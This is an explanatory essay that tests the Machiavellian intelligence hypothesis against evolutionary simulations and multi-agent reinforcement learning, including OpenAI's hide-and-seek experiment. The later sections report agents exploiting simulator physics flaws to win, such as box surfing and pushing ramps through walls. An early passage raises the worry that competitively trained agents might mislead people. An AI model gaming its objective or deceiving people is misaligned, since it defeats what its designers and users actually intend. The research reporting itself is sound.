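# Social competition in multi-agent reinforcement learning as an artificial test of Machiavellian intelligence

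## What is the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, and how can machine training test it?

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is that monkeys, apes and humans evolved to be clever because the hardest problems in their lives come from other primates, who compete with them for food and mates, form alliances, and are clever themselves. Biologists have debated the idea since the 1970s. They have mostly had to compare the brains and social habits of living species, because nobody can rerun primate evolution without social life.

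Computer scientists can run something like that experiment on machines. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, so each one's success depends on what the others have learned. Researchers can vary the number of rivals a program meets, or remove them all, and then measure what the program can do. If the hypothesis describes a real mechanism, some of its effects should appear in these programs. The results also matter for AI safety because developers already train AI agents against each other, and an agent that has learned to mislead its rivals might also mislead people.

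### The argument from social life

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gave the theory its best-known early form in *The social function of intellect* (1976). Apes reason impressively in laboratories, but he had never heard of a wild ape fully using that ability on a practical problem. During two months in the Virunga mountains, he watched gorillas do little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do use tools, such as the probes they push into termite mounds, but they learn these techniques by trial and error or by copying an older animal. Natural selection tends to remove abilities that consume resources but have no use, so Humphrey asked what all this reasoning was for.

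Humphrey's answer was other animals. Robinson Crusoe had practical problems to solve when he was alone on his island, but Humphrey thought Man Friday's arrival was what made his life difficult. A social animal gains from holding its group together and from outmanoeuvring the others in it, so it has to predict what they will do. The evidence it has is ambiguous and changes partly because of its own behaviour. Humphrey compared this to chess, where each move allows several replies and a good player thinks ahead through the possible sequences.

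What makes this more than a claim about difficulty is a feedback loop:

1. Some individuals are better than others at outwitting their companions.
2. Their social success brings them more surviving offspring.
3. If the ability is heritable, it spreads, and the average member of the group becomes cleverer.
4. Each animal now has to outwit cleverer companions than its ancestors did. A level of ability that once brought success no longer does, and selection favours still more.

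Outwitting companions gets harder as a species gets cleverer, unlike practical tasks such as fishing termites from a mound. Humphrey called this process a ratchet and stressed that the adversaries belong to the same breeding community, so each generation faces rivals who have inherited the 
previous winners' abilities. He expected the process to reach a limit, because an animal that spends all morning on social business has to be twice as productive in the afternoon, and at some point the arguments would take too long. "Machiavellian dynamic" is a convenient name for the loop in which cleverer rivals make cleverness more valuable, which produces still cleverer rivals.

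The primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten later introduced the word "Machiavellian" with their book *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), which reprinted the early theoretical papers alongside field studies. In *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, Byrne (2018) objected to readers who took the word to cover only nasty behaviour. Grooming a future ally or making up after a fight counts just as much as deceit, as long as the animal or its kin ultimately benefits. A contest with one winner and one loser therefore captures only part of what he and Whiten meant.

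### A disputed theory

Primatologists still argue about how much the hypothesis explains. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2017) reviews its many rivals, each of which has some evidence behind it. According to some, large brains help primates find food that is scattered or hard to extract. According to others, they help primates learn from companions. Dunbar and Shultz favour the social brain hypothesis, in which primates protect themselves from predators by living in stable groups and need large brains to keep those groups together.

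Dunbar and Shultz's main objection to the Machiavellian version is that it doesn't explain why animals live in groups, since an animal exploited by its companions would have reason to leave. It also wrongly predicts large brains and scheming in antelope and their relatives, which gather in loose herds on rich pasture and so have plenty of companions to exploit. Dunbar and Shultz suspect that large groups lead to Machiavellian behaviour, rather than the reverse. This seems right, but it weakens the hypothesis mainly as a complete account of primate evolution. Humphrey had explained groups separately, as places where the young can learn survival skills in safety, and his ratchet starts only once such groups exist.

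The statistical evidence is inconclusive. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) used a larger sample of primates than earlier studies and found that fruit-eaters have bigger brains than leaf-eaters, while none of several measures of social life predicted brain size once they had accounted for body size and ancestry. However, *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (2024) pooled studies of brains and cognitive performance across several groups of animals and found support for a link with social life. The Social Intelligence Hypothesis is broader than the Machiavellian one because it covers the demands of cooperation as well as rivalry.

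Some of the conflict may come from treating all social life as equally demanding. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) compares two bird species. Australian magpies that grow up in larger groups do better on cognitive tests, but group size makes no difference among pied babblers. Magpie groups contain several breeding females and many unrelated birds, so members have conflicting interests and reason to keep track of one another. Babblers live with relatives and only the dominant birds breed, so they have much less to negotiate. If this explanation is correct, the number of companions matters less than whether their interests diverge.

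The cultural hypothesis proposes a rival feedback loop, in which human brains grew to absorb an increasing stock of learned know-how, and better learners added to that stock, making learning more valuable still. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, tested the two ideas against each other with 280 children aged three to seven. A child divided four stickers between two baskets, an adult chose a basket, and the child kept the other. Beforehand the child had watched two adults play. In one version the adults' split was always even, which reveals nothing about whether the person choosing is greedy. A strategist should then play like a child who never saw the split, while an imitator should divide the stickers evenly. The children kept copying over four rounds, even though they sometimes lost stickers by doing so. Those who were better at understanding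 other people's minds copied more selectively, but they were no better at exploiting their partner. This is only indirect evidence against the Machiavellian hypothesis, since what children in Vancouver do first with their social abilities is weak evidence about why those abilities evolved.

Byrne no longer thinks the hypothesis can completely explain why some animals are more intelligent than others. One problem is that great apes show signs of representing what others see or know, yet many monkeys live in larger groups than any ape does. He still considers the social challenge important, but its effect has been hard to separate from everything else that varies between species. Dunbar and Shultz point out that virtually all the evidence on primate brains is correlational.

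### Agents, rewards and games

In a postscript to his essay, Humphrey proposed a test of social skill in which the subject could reach a goal only by adapting to conditions that kept changing, partly because of its own behaviour. The subject's partner could be a "social robot" controlled by a computer. Multi-agent reinforcement learning goes further by making both partners programs that learn.

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, usually a neural network that takes in an observation *o* and gives each possible action *a* a probability, written π(*a* | *o*). From time to time the agent receives a reward, which is a number, such as +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for adjusting the network to increase the total reward the agent can expect.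 Roughly speaking, actions that led to more reward than usual become more probable. The agent starts out acting more or less at random and can learn without being shown the right moves.

When several agents share an environment, the reward a policy earns depends on the other agents' policies. The population is the set of agents that meet in training. In some experiments its members all run copies of one policy, while in others each has its own.

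The rules for giving reward determine what kind of game the agents play. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a fishery, for example, each boat does better by catching more, but all of them suffer if the fish run out. Primate life as Humphrey described it is a mixed-motive game. Many of the best-known successes in machine learning come from zero-sum games, so they test only the competitive half of his theory.

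A common way to train an agent for a zero-sum game is self-play, in which it competes against current or past copies of itself. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin et al., 2024) explains why this works better than practising against a champion. A beginner would never beat a grandmaster, so it would never receive the reward it is meant to learn from. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time, and its opponent improves as fast as it does. Self-play is also the closest machine counterpart to Humphrey's breeding community, because every improvement in the player also improves its opponent.

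### A curriculum that no one designed

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical paper from the AI company DeepMind, explicitly connects this kind of training to the evolution of intelligence. Its opening example is the board game Go.

In a one-player version of Go, you would place black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and try to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all the way round the edge, and a learner who has found it has nothing more to discover. In the real game, a second player places a white stone after each black one. White can look for an answer to whatever plan Black settles on, and if White finds one, Black needs a new plan. The board is the same, but the two-player game has occupied people for thousands of years.

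Leibo and colleagues call the resulting series of problems an autocurriculum, because learning agents create new challenges for each other without a designer setting them. By "challenge" they mean a change in how well one policy does relative to others. Suppose a rival always plays strategy A, against which every reply earns the same. The agent then has nothing to learn. If the rival switches to strategy B, against which some replies earn more than others, the agent has to learn which ones. Its new strategy may in turn give the rival a reason to change.

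In most of these environments, an agent must both choose a good reply to its rival's strategy and learn to carry it out by combining elementary actions such as steps and turns. If the rival changes strategy, the agent may therefore have to learn a skill it would otherwise never have practised. Competition might in this way produce new abilities, as well as new preferences among existing ones.

A reinforcement learning agent that always takes the action it currently rates best may never find a better one, while an agent that keeps experimenting wastes effort. Designers normally have to balance exploiting what the agent knows against exploring what it does not. Leibo and colleagues argue that an agent can do both at once when it learns among other learners, and call this "exploration by exploitation". The agent keeps doing what has worked best so far, but still ends up in unfamiliar situations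 because its rivals have changed.

Leibo and colleagues then name Humphrey's theory as an example of a competitive autocurriculum. In this theory, cleverer companions take more skill to manipulate, and the cycle repeats until anatomy prevents the brain from growing further. They do not claim that such a process always produces improvement. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, learners can keep challenging each other with the same few strategies forever without getting better. They also think that competition and the problems of organising cooperation both shaped human intelligence.

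### Five predictions

Testing the hypothesis on machines requires working out what it implies for them. The following predictions are an interpretation of the theory; neither Humphrey nor Byrne and Whiten published such a list.

1. Ability escalates. Agents that train against each other should get better in a sense that lasts, so that later agents beat old rivals as well as current ones. Constant change of strategy is not enough, since rock-paper-scissors players can manage that without any gain in ability.

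2. More rivals, and more varied ones, strengthen the effect. Humphrey thought that Crusoe would have needed his wits even more if Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday had turned up as well. Variety probably matters more than numbers. Byrne stresses that the theory applies to animals that know their companions as individuals and treat them differently, which is why a big anonymous herd does not count.

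3. Agents come to model one another. If success depends on anticipating a particular rival, then information about what that rival is likely to do should form inside the agent and influence its actions. This falls well short of theory of mind, which means representing what another agent sees, believes or wants. Byrne argues that good perception, good memory and fast learning could support most of the social complexity seen in animals, so the hypothesis does not strictly require the more demanding ability.

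4. Deception appears. Dunbar and Shultz treat tactical deception (roughly, misusing a normally honest act to mislead a companion) as the defining mark of the hypothesis, and its frequency across primate species does go with the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. For Byrne it is one tactic among many. In either case one should expect it only where agents have conflicting interests and where one agent's actions depend on what it can infer from another's behaviour.

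5. The abilities serve outside the contest. Humphrey believed that the intelligence behind science and philosophy was essentially social intelligence put to new use. Without some such transfer, competition would explain why animals are good at competing, and leave their general intelligence where it was. The prediction is less secure than the others, because, as Byrne notes, researchers have never agreed on whether the hypothesis implies general intelligence or a specialised social faculty.

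These predictions can fail separately. A population might escalate without any deception, for instance, or deceive skilfully and be useless at everything else.

### What a simulation can establish

The main advantage of training experiments is that researchers can control the conditions. They can give one group of agents rivals and have another group practise alone for the same length of time, with identical networks and in the same environment. They can also repeat the run with different random starting points. If only the agents with rivals develop some ability, competition caused the difference. Primatologists cannot draw that kind of conclusion as confidently by comparing species.

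A positive result of this kind shows that social competition is enough to produce the ability under the conditions of the experiment, but not that it did so in primates. Similarly, chemists can make amino acids by passing sparks through a mixture of gases, but how these molecules formed on the early Earth remains an open question. The demands of foraging or cultural learning might also be enough to produce intelligence, and only evidence from real animals can establish which of these pressures did so.

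Negative results are harder to interpret. If agents fail to develop deception, the hypothesis may be wrong, but it may also be that the game left no room for lying or the training stopped too soon. These experiments also cannot answer the objection about group living, because the designer puts the agents together and they cannot leave.

Learning also differs from evolution. Humphrey's ratchet works on genes over many generations, whereas reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single network of fixed size. Leibo and colleagues treat both species and learning agents as "adaptive units", arguing that many of the same principles apply to both. That is reasonable for the autocurriculum. But a network that cannot grow has no equivalent of an expanding brain, and brain expansion is a large part of what the hypothesis was meant to explain. Testing that part requires simulated evolution, in which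 networks inherit their size from their parents and selection can change it.

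## Do simulations of evolution show social competition selecting for intelligence?

Biologists simulated the evolution of intelligence under social competition before deep learning researchers took up the hypothesis. In these simulations, bigger brains typically carry a built-in disadvantage, while individuals who do well socially leave more offspring. Brains should therefore grow only if their social benefits outweigh the disadvantage.

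In two models, published in 2006 and 2012, social competition selected for intelligence under certain conditions. A third, from 2013, addressed the narrower question of when deception is advantageous. How much the models support Humphrey's hypothesis depends on their assumptions, and the 2006 model assumes the most.

### Competing for mates

In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, Gavrilets and Vose (2006) simulated a single group of 50 to 150 individuals in which males use social tricks to compete for mates. A male occasionally invents a trick, and he can also copy tricks others know. Each trick is rated from 0 to 1 on how much it helps in a contest and on how complex it is. Better tricks tend to be more complex, and complex tricks take longer to learn.

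Genes control two features of the brain. Learning ability determines how quickly an individual picks up tricks, and cerebral capacity determines how many tricks the brain can hold. More of either makes an individual less likely to survive to adulthood, which represents disadvantages such as the energy a large brain uses and the danger of giving birth to a large-headed child. At the start, everyone has neither.

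Let *m* be the total value of the tricks a male knows. The probability that male 1 beats male 2 is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp[−γ(*m*₁ − *m*₂)])

where γ determines how much an advantage in tricks matters. Two males with equal totals each win half the time. Since only the difference between the totals counts, a trick that both males know helps neither of them. This is a simple version of the Machiavellian dynamic: a trick loses its value as rivals learn it, and a male then needs others to stay ahead.

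The simulated populations went through three phases:

1. In the dormant phase, both traits stay close to zero for thousands of generations. Learning ability is useless without somewhere to store tricks, and capacity is useless without the ability to fill it. A mutation that improves only one of them just makes its owner more likely to die young.

2. The "cognitive explosion" begins when some individuals have both traits and live long enough to copy tricks from others. They win more contests and have more children. As more males remember tricks, there is more to learn, so a better brain becomes more valuable still.

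3. In the saturation phase, the costs of large brains stop any further increase. This applies mainly to learning ability, which settled at an intermediate level. Cerebral capacity kept rising until it reached the maximum that the program allowed.

With realistic settings, the explosion began after 5,000 to 25,000 generations. Gavrilets and Vose conclude that substantial cognitive abilities can evolve in 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 200,000 to 400,000 years at 20 years per generation.

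The explosion started sooner in larger populations. Gavrilets and Vose attribute this to the greater number of births, which produces more mutations, so the right combination turns up earlier. The earlier start is therefore not necessarily evidence that having more rivals strengthens the effect. Larger populations did also end up with somewhat greater abilities.

One set of runs varied a more clearly social factor, the maximum number of females a male could fertilise if he won all his contests. With maximums of 5, 10 and 20, average cerebral capacity reached 47.5, 54.5 and 57.0 tricks out of a possible 64, while average learning ability rose from 0.30 to 0.36. Quadrupling the maximum therefore increased both traits by about a fifth.

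Surprisingly, the tricks in circulation became simpler. Complex tricks helped males more over a lifetime, but simple ones were easier to copy, so they spread faster and crowded the complex ones out. This does not fit well with Humphrey's ratchet, in which companions become ever harder to outwit. Here the males ended up knowing many more tricks, each fairly easy.

Gavrilets and Vose built a good deal of the hypothesis into their model. They assumed that tricks win contests, that winning brings more matings, and that learning tricks takes a brain that reduces survival. The survival penalty is modest, since a child with the highest possible values of both traits still has a 78% chance of reaching adulthood. More importantly, a trick has a fixed value that doesn't depend on what the rival does, so no trick can counter another. A male with a higher total is the favourite against everyone with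 a lower one, which rules out any rock-paper-scissors pattern. The simulation shows that the feedback loop can start from nothing and how long it might take, but it can't show that competition between real rivals would keep raising intelligence rather than cycle through the same strategies.

### Is it rivalry or culture?

It is also unclear how much of the explosion comes from competition. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, say that Gavrilets and Vose's model "might equally be viewed as a model of culture". The loop runs because the males have useful things to copy, and it would presumably run just as well if those things were useful for something other than competition.

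*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) simulates individuals that hunt together and divide the food. They can learn Machiavellian tricks, which get them a larger share, or hunting skills, which bring in more food for the whole group. When individuals could learn only tricks, the population went through the same main stages as in the earlier model: a dormant phase, then runaway growth, then a drift towards simpler tricks. Brains shrank a little at the end because individuals didn't live long enough to fill a large memory with small tricks.

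When individuals could learn only hunting skills, brain size depended on competition between groups. Brains stayed small when the whole population formed a single group. When many small groups competed strongly for food, brains grew even larger than they had with Machiavellian tricks. Tricks showed the opposite pattern, producing the largest brains when there was no competition between groups. When individuals could learn both skills and tricks, brains grew at every level of competition.

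Rivalry within a group can start the process, but so can other useful knowledge. This makes Gavrilets and Vose's result weaker evidence for the Machiavellian hypothesis in particular, since it could also support the cultural hypothesis.

Muthukrishna and colleagues' own simulation also suggests that higher stakes are not always better. Its individuals can learn from others or work things out alone. Runaway growth was most common when successful individuals had only slightly more offspring than the rest. Stronger competition favoured individuals with big brains who learned alone, and these populations often went extinct. Gavrilets and Vose could not have found this, because a better brain in their model makes a male better at copying tricks but not at inventing them.

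### Letting networks grow

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) gave each individual a small neural network, and selection determined whether extra neurons spread. The model therefore did not assume that intelligence brings success.

Each population contained 50 individuals, and in every generation each one played a repeated game against all the others. In each round, both players chose to cooperate or defect. Each player's neural network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and output a probability of cooperating in the next. The network could have up to ten neurons to process this information and ten more to remember earlier rounds. An individual without any of these neurons repeated its inherited first move in every round.

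An individual's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for each neuron. Fitter individuals were more likely to reproduce, and mutations could add or remove neurons or change the strength of their connections. McNally and colleagues ran this for 50,000 generations, ten times for each of two games. The payoffs to a player were:

| Player's move | Opponent's move | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
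|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 7 | 8 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game are both mixed-motive games, in which the two players earn the most in total if both cooperate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more whatever the opponent does, so nobody should cooperate. The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to do the shovelling, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. A player therefore does better by cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator, and a population playing single rounds settles at a mixture of cooperation and defection. With these payoffs and 50 players, 23% of moves are cooperative.

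Repeated rounds let players react to each other. The networks evolved strategies resembling tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and Pavlov, which repeats its own last move if that move scored well. Many networks used longer memories than these strategies do, for example by retaliating only after two defections.

To measure selection for intelligence, McNally and colleagues calculated the covariance between fitness *w* and number of neurons *i* in each generation:

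Cov(*w*, *i*) = average of (*w* − *w̄*)(*i* − *ī*)

where *w̄* and *ī* are the population averages. The covariance is positive when individuals with more neurons than average also tend to be fitter than average. Because fitness already includes the penalty, a positive value means that the extra neurons more than paid for themselves.

In both games, selection for intelligence peaked as cooperation rose above the level expected from single rounds. At that point the population has both cooperators to find and defectors to avoid, so an individual that can tell them apart does better than one that treats everyone alike.

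The two games differed when cooperation declined. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fall towards zero usually means unconditional defectors are taking over, and they need no neurons. In the snowdrift game, cooperation can fall back towards 23% because of more sophisticated exploiters, such as players that punish each defection twice or that cooperate at first and then switch to defecting. These strategies require memory, so selection could favour intelligence when cooperation is falling as well as when it is rising.

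McNally and colleagues also found signs of an arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence was stronger in generations with more players resembling tit-for-tat or Pavlov, with rank correlations of 0.20 and 0.24. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.32 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but slightly negative when cooperation was rarer. This is because conditional cooperators need cooperative partners. There is always some cooperation in the snowdrift game, but in the prisoner's dilemma other strategies or luck must first produce it.

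This is better evidence for the Machiavellian dynamic than the mating model provides, because the programmers didn't build in a benefit for having neurons. It still leaves some doubt about how far the dynamic goes. A network needs at least one neuron to react to its opponent, and a covariance doesn't show whether selection favoured gaining a first neuron or adding a tenth. The evidence for an arms race also rests on correlations between generations. A direct test would have evolved some networks against opponents that never changed and compared them with networks whose opponents evolved too.

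The populations could also go through cycles instead of steadily improving. When conditional cooperators had made cooperation common, players that always cooperated could replace them, since they did equally well without the fitness penalty for neurons. Defectors then exploited these simple cooperators, cooperation collapsed, and the cycle could begin again. McNally and colleagues measured selection for larger networks and describe neuron count as a measure of the potential for complex behaviour, but this measure doesn't establish that later networks would have beaten earlier ones.

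### Why deceivers need cooperators

The players that cooperated at first and then defected were exploiting their opponents' willingness to reciprocate. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, turned this into a separate model, with three types of individual playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma:

- Conditional cooperators try to cooperate only with individuals who cooperate. Cooperating costs them *c* and gives their partner a benefit *b*. They make mistakes, and cooperate with known defectors in a proportion *s* of interactions.
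- Honest defectors never cooperate and do nothing to hide it.
- Tactical deceivers never cooperate either, but they pay a cost *d* to conceal this, for instance by cheating only when nobody is watching. A conditional cooperator fails to recognise them with probability *q*.

A deceiver receives cooperation whenever the concealment works, and sometimes by mistake when it doesn't. The total proportion is *k* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*. If *C*, *T* and *H* are the shares of cooperators, deceivers and honest defectors in the population, their average payoffs per round are:

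- Conditional cooperators: (*b* − *c*)*C* − *ckT* − *csH*
- Tactical deceivers: *bkC* − *d*
- Honest defectors: *bsC*

Suppose that *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5, *s* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1. In a population of almost all conditional cooperators, each cooperator earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. An honest defector would earn only 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so it would do worse than the cooperators.

A deceiver's payoff depends on *q*, the probability that deception goes undetected. If *q* is 0.8, then *k* = 0.84 and a deceiver earns 1.5 × 0.84 − 0.1 = 1.16, which is more than cooperators earn, so deceivers spread. If *q* is 0.5, *k* falls to 0.6 and a deceiver earns 0.8, so deceivers die out. Deceivers and cooperators earn the same when *q* = 2/3.

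Once deceivers have replaced all the cooperators, concealment still reduces each deceiver's payoff by 0.1 but no longer brings any benefit. Honest defectors do better with a payoff of zero, so they take over, leaving neither deception nor cooperation.

Deception lasts only if it becomes less effective as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson suggest that cooperators would learn to spot deceivers after meeting enough of them, and use the simplest formula for this, *q* = 1 − *T*. In the example, the population then settles at half cooperators and half deceivers, where *q* is 0.5 and both types earn 0.35. An honest defector would earn only 0.15, so it can't invade. In a population of only cooperators, everyone would earn 1.0.

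McNally and Jackson also compared 24 species of non-human primates and found more reports of tactical deception in species that cooperate in more ways (forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young), even after allowing for neocortex size and research effort. Nearly all the reports are anecdotes, so McNally and Jackson regard the comparison as initial support for their theory.

The model treats deception as a ready-made strategy with a fixed penalty and does not simulate brains, so it can show when deception is advantageous but not how the ability would evolve or whether it takes much intelligence. The lasting mixture of cooperators and deceivers also depends on the assumption that detection improves as deceivers become more common. McNally and Jackson recommended evolving neural networks as a next step, and cited an experiment in which robots with conflicting interests came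 to suppress information.

Even so, the model shows that a deceiver gains nothing from conflict alone, a point the usual picture of Machiavellian competition leaves out. A deceiver among honest defectors earns −0.1, because nobody was going to cooperate anyway. Similarly, in the neural network model, neurons are wasted in a prisoner's dilemma where everyone always defects. In both models, intelligence or deceit is an advantage because some individuals cooperate only under certain conditions, and others can gain by meeting those conditions or appearing to. Deception can be useful in other ways, as bluffing is in poker, but this kind depends on trust. The mating model is the exception, since its males never cooperate, but Gavrilets and Vose assumed from the start that tricks win contests.

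The ability to understand others may also help create the cooperation that deceivers exploit. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that infers other agents' beliefs and desires from their behaviour, and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. This agent led cooperation to emerge in evolutionary simulations, although the researchers built in its ability to understand others rather than letting it evolve.

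Conflict between groups can make cooperation more valuable. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) modelled the evolution of collaborative ability, meaning how effectively group members combine their efforts. When a group struggles against nature, for example by defending itself from predators, small efforts may achieve nothing, and individuals are tempted to leave the work to others. When groups fight each other, success depends on doing better than the rival group, so even a small improvement helps. Collaborative ability evolved under much broader conditions when groups fought each other. Larger groups made its evolution harder in both cases, which is another reason not to treat the number of companions as a measure of social pressure.

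### Could an arms race produce a human-sized brain?

None of these models predicts how large a brain should become. The modellers chose the penalties for larger brains, so the models can show that selection favours some increase in size, but not whether it would produce anything like a human brain.

González-Forero (2024) based the model in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* on measured energy requirements. A kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. Individuals in the model use skills stored in the brain to obtain energy. They face four kinds of challenge: working alone against nature, working with a partner against nature, outsmarting another individual, and joining a partner to outsmart another pair.

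Competition between individuals started arms races in brain size, but these did not lead to stable brains and bodies of human size because the energy demands were too high. The mixture that best reproduced modern humans was 60% solitary challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. Brains also reached human size only if individuals kept benefiting from learning even when they were already skilled, perhaps because their culture had accumulated a lot to learn.

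This is the most serious challenge to the Machiavellian account from any of the simulations, but it has its own assumptions. Skills in this model only help individuals obtain energy, so a trick that wins mates but not food, the kind Gavrilets and Vose studied, would have no effect. González-Forero also fitted the proportions of the four challenges to known brain and body sizes. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025), González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that there are few data to check these proportions against.

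In his model, cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills without having to maintain a large brain themselves. This also seems to contradict McNally and colleagues, but the two models treat cooperation differently. Partners in his model pool their skills automatically, so they don't have to remember who cheated last time or work out who is likely to cheat next. Extra neurons helped McNally and colleagues' networks because those networks had to choose whether to cooperate.

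## What did agents learn by playing hide-and-seek against each other?

In the evolutionary models, programmers limited individuals to using a trick from a fixed set, or to cooperating or defecting. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put learning agents in a simulated physical world and left them to find their own tricks. Over hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek, the agents learned to build shelters, climb over walls with ramps and deprive each other of tools, although they never received a reward for touching an object. The experiment supports the idea that clever rivals create a need for new abilities, but the abilities the agents learned were mostly ways of handling objects and had little to do with understanding the rival.

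### The game

Each arena contains one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms in random places. The agents are spheres that can move, grab nearby objects and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent receives positions and speeds rather than images, and only for objects and other agents that are in front of it with nothing blocking its view.

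A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, nobody earns a reward and the seekers cannot move, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the arena. At every later step, each hider gets +1 if all hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. The game is zero-sum between the teams, and teammates have identical interests.

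The agents trained by self-play, all using copies of one policy whose input included which side it was on. When Baker and colleagues instead gave each agent its own policy, the agents reached the same six stages but needed more games.

A second network, the critic, helped with training by estimating how much reward an agent could expect. Comparing this estimate with the actual reward shows whether an action turned out better than usual. The critic received information about the whole arena, including everything hidden from the agent, but it was not used to choose actions during a game.

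### Six stages

Each new strategy paid because of what the other team had already learned:

1. **Chasing.** Seekers learned to pursue hiders and keep them in view, and hiders learned to run away.

2. **Shelters.** After about 25 million games, hiders began using the preparation phase to push boxes together or against walls and lock them. A hider in the open can be caught at any moment, but seekers could do nothing about a locked shelter.

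3. **Ramps.** It took another 75 million games for seekers to learn to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in. Ramps had been there from the beginning, but seekers had little use for them until hiders were behind walls.

4. **Locking ramps away.** Only 10 million games later, hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before they built a shelter. This probably came quickly because they already knew how to drag and lock boxes.

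5. **Box surfing.** After 380 million games in all, seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

6. **Locking every box.** Hiders responded by locking all the boxes they weren't using before they built their shelter.

The last defence often failed because one or two hiders didn't have time to lock everything. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Hiders also divided the work of building shelters, often with each fetching a different box.

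This sequence is closer to Humphrey's ratchet than the mating model was, because each team's success gave the other a new problem. But the sequence was short, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the game allows a limited range of strategies and will probably never go beyond the sixth stage.

### Exploiting the simulator

Box surfing works because of a quirk in the simulated physics. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground, so if it grabs the box it is standing on and then moves, the box moves with it. A real person couldn't do this, because they would have nothing outside the box to push against. Locking the ramps didn't prevent box surfing, since a seeker could still use a locked ramp to climb onto a box.

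The agents found other flaws too. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an early version of the arena with no boundaries. Hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, using it to block the seekers' view. The researchers enclosed the arena and added a penalty for going too far outside it. Later, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach. According to the technology site Packt Hub, seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air.

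Computer graphics researchers had seen similar behavior before. Karl Sims's video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes outtakes in which simulated creatures that he evolved in the early 1990s found unexpected ways to cheat.

Two of the six stages depended on a flaw in the simulated physics, which affects how much the stages prove. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage, locking the ramps away, to be the last, and without the flaw it might have been. Only the first four stages therefore show what competition produced in the game as its designers understood it. On the other hand, the agents had no information about which physical laws their designers intended, and competition rewarded whatever worked, as natural selection does.

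### What the progression depended on

Competition alone was not enough to get agents to the fourth stage. The standard set-up needed 132 million games, or 34 hours on a large computing system, to reach it (slightly more than the sum of the rounded figures above). Batch size, the amount of experience the algorithm uses for each adjustment to the network, was also important. The standard batch contained 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving it made little difference to the number of games required, but OpenAI, the company where most of the team worked, reported that runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never reached the fourth stage in the games allowed. With the same computing budget, agents also failed to get past ramp use if the critic could see only what the agent saw.

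The arena had to vary as well. Baker and colleagues made it more uniform step by step and counted the stages that still appeared:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | 2 |

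In this experiment, the physical surroundings mattered at least as much as the number of rivals. When walls were placed at random, one hider and one seeker were enough to produce the full sequence of strategies. Larger teams helped only when there were no walls, and even then they may have helped by making the games more varied rather than more social.

Learning also took far longer when Baker and colleagues changed the minimum number of long boxes or gave each agent its own lock instead of one shared by the team.

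### Later versions

Other researchers have reproduced parts of the sequence. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a simpler arena from the original project, with a single room that hiders can close off. Agents can't lock ramps there, so hiders learn to pull the ramp into the room before they block the doors. Chen and colleagues often started games from situations in which the agents still had a lot to learn, rather than always from the beginning. The agents went through all four stages of this version with half the experience that ordinary self-play required.

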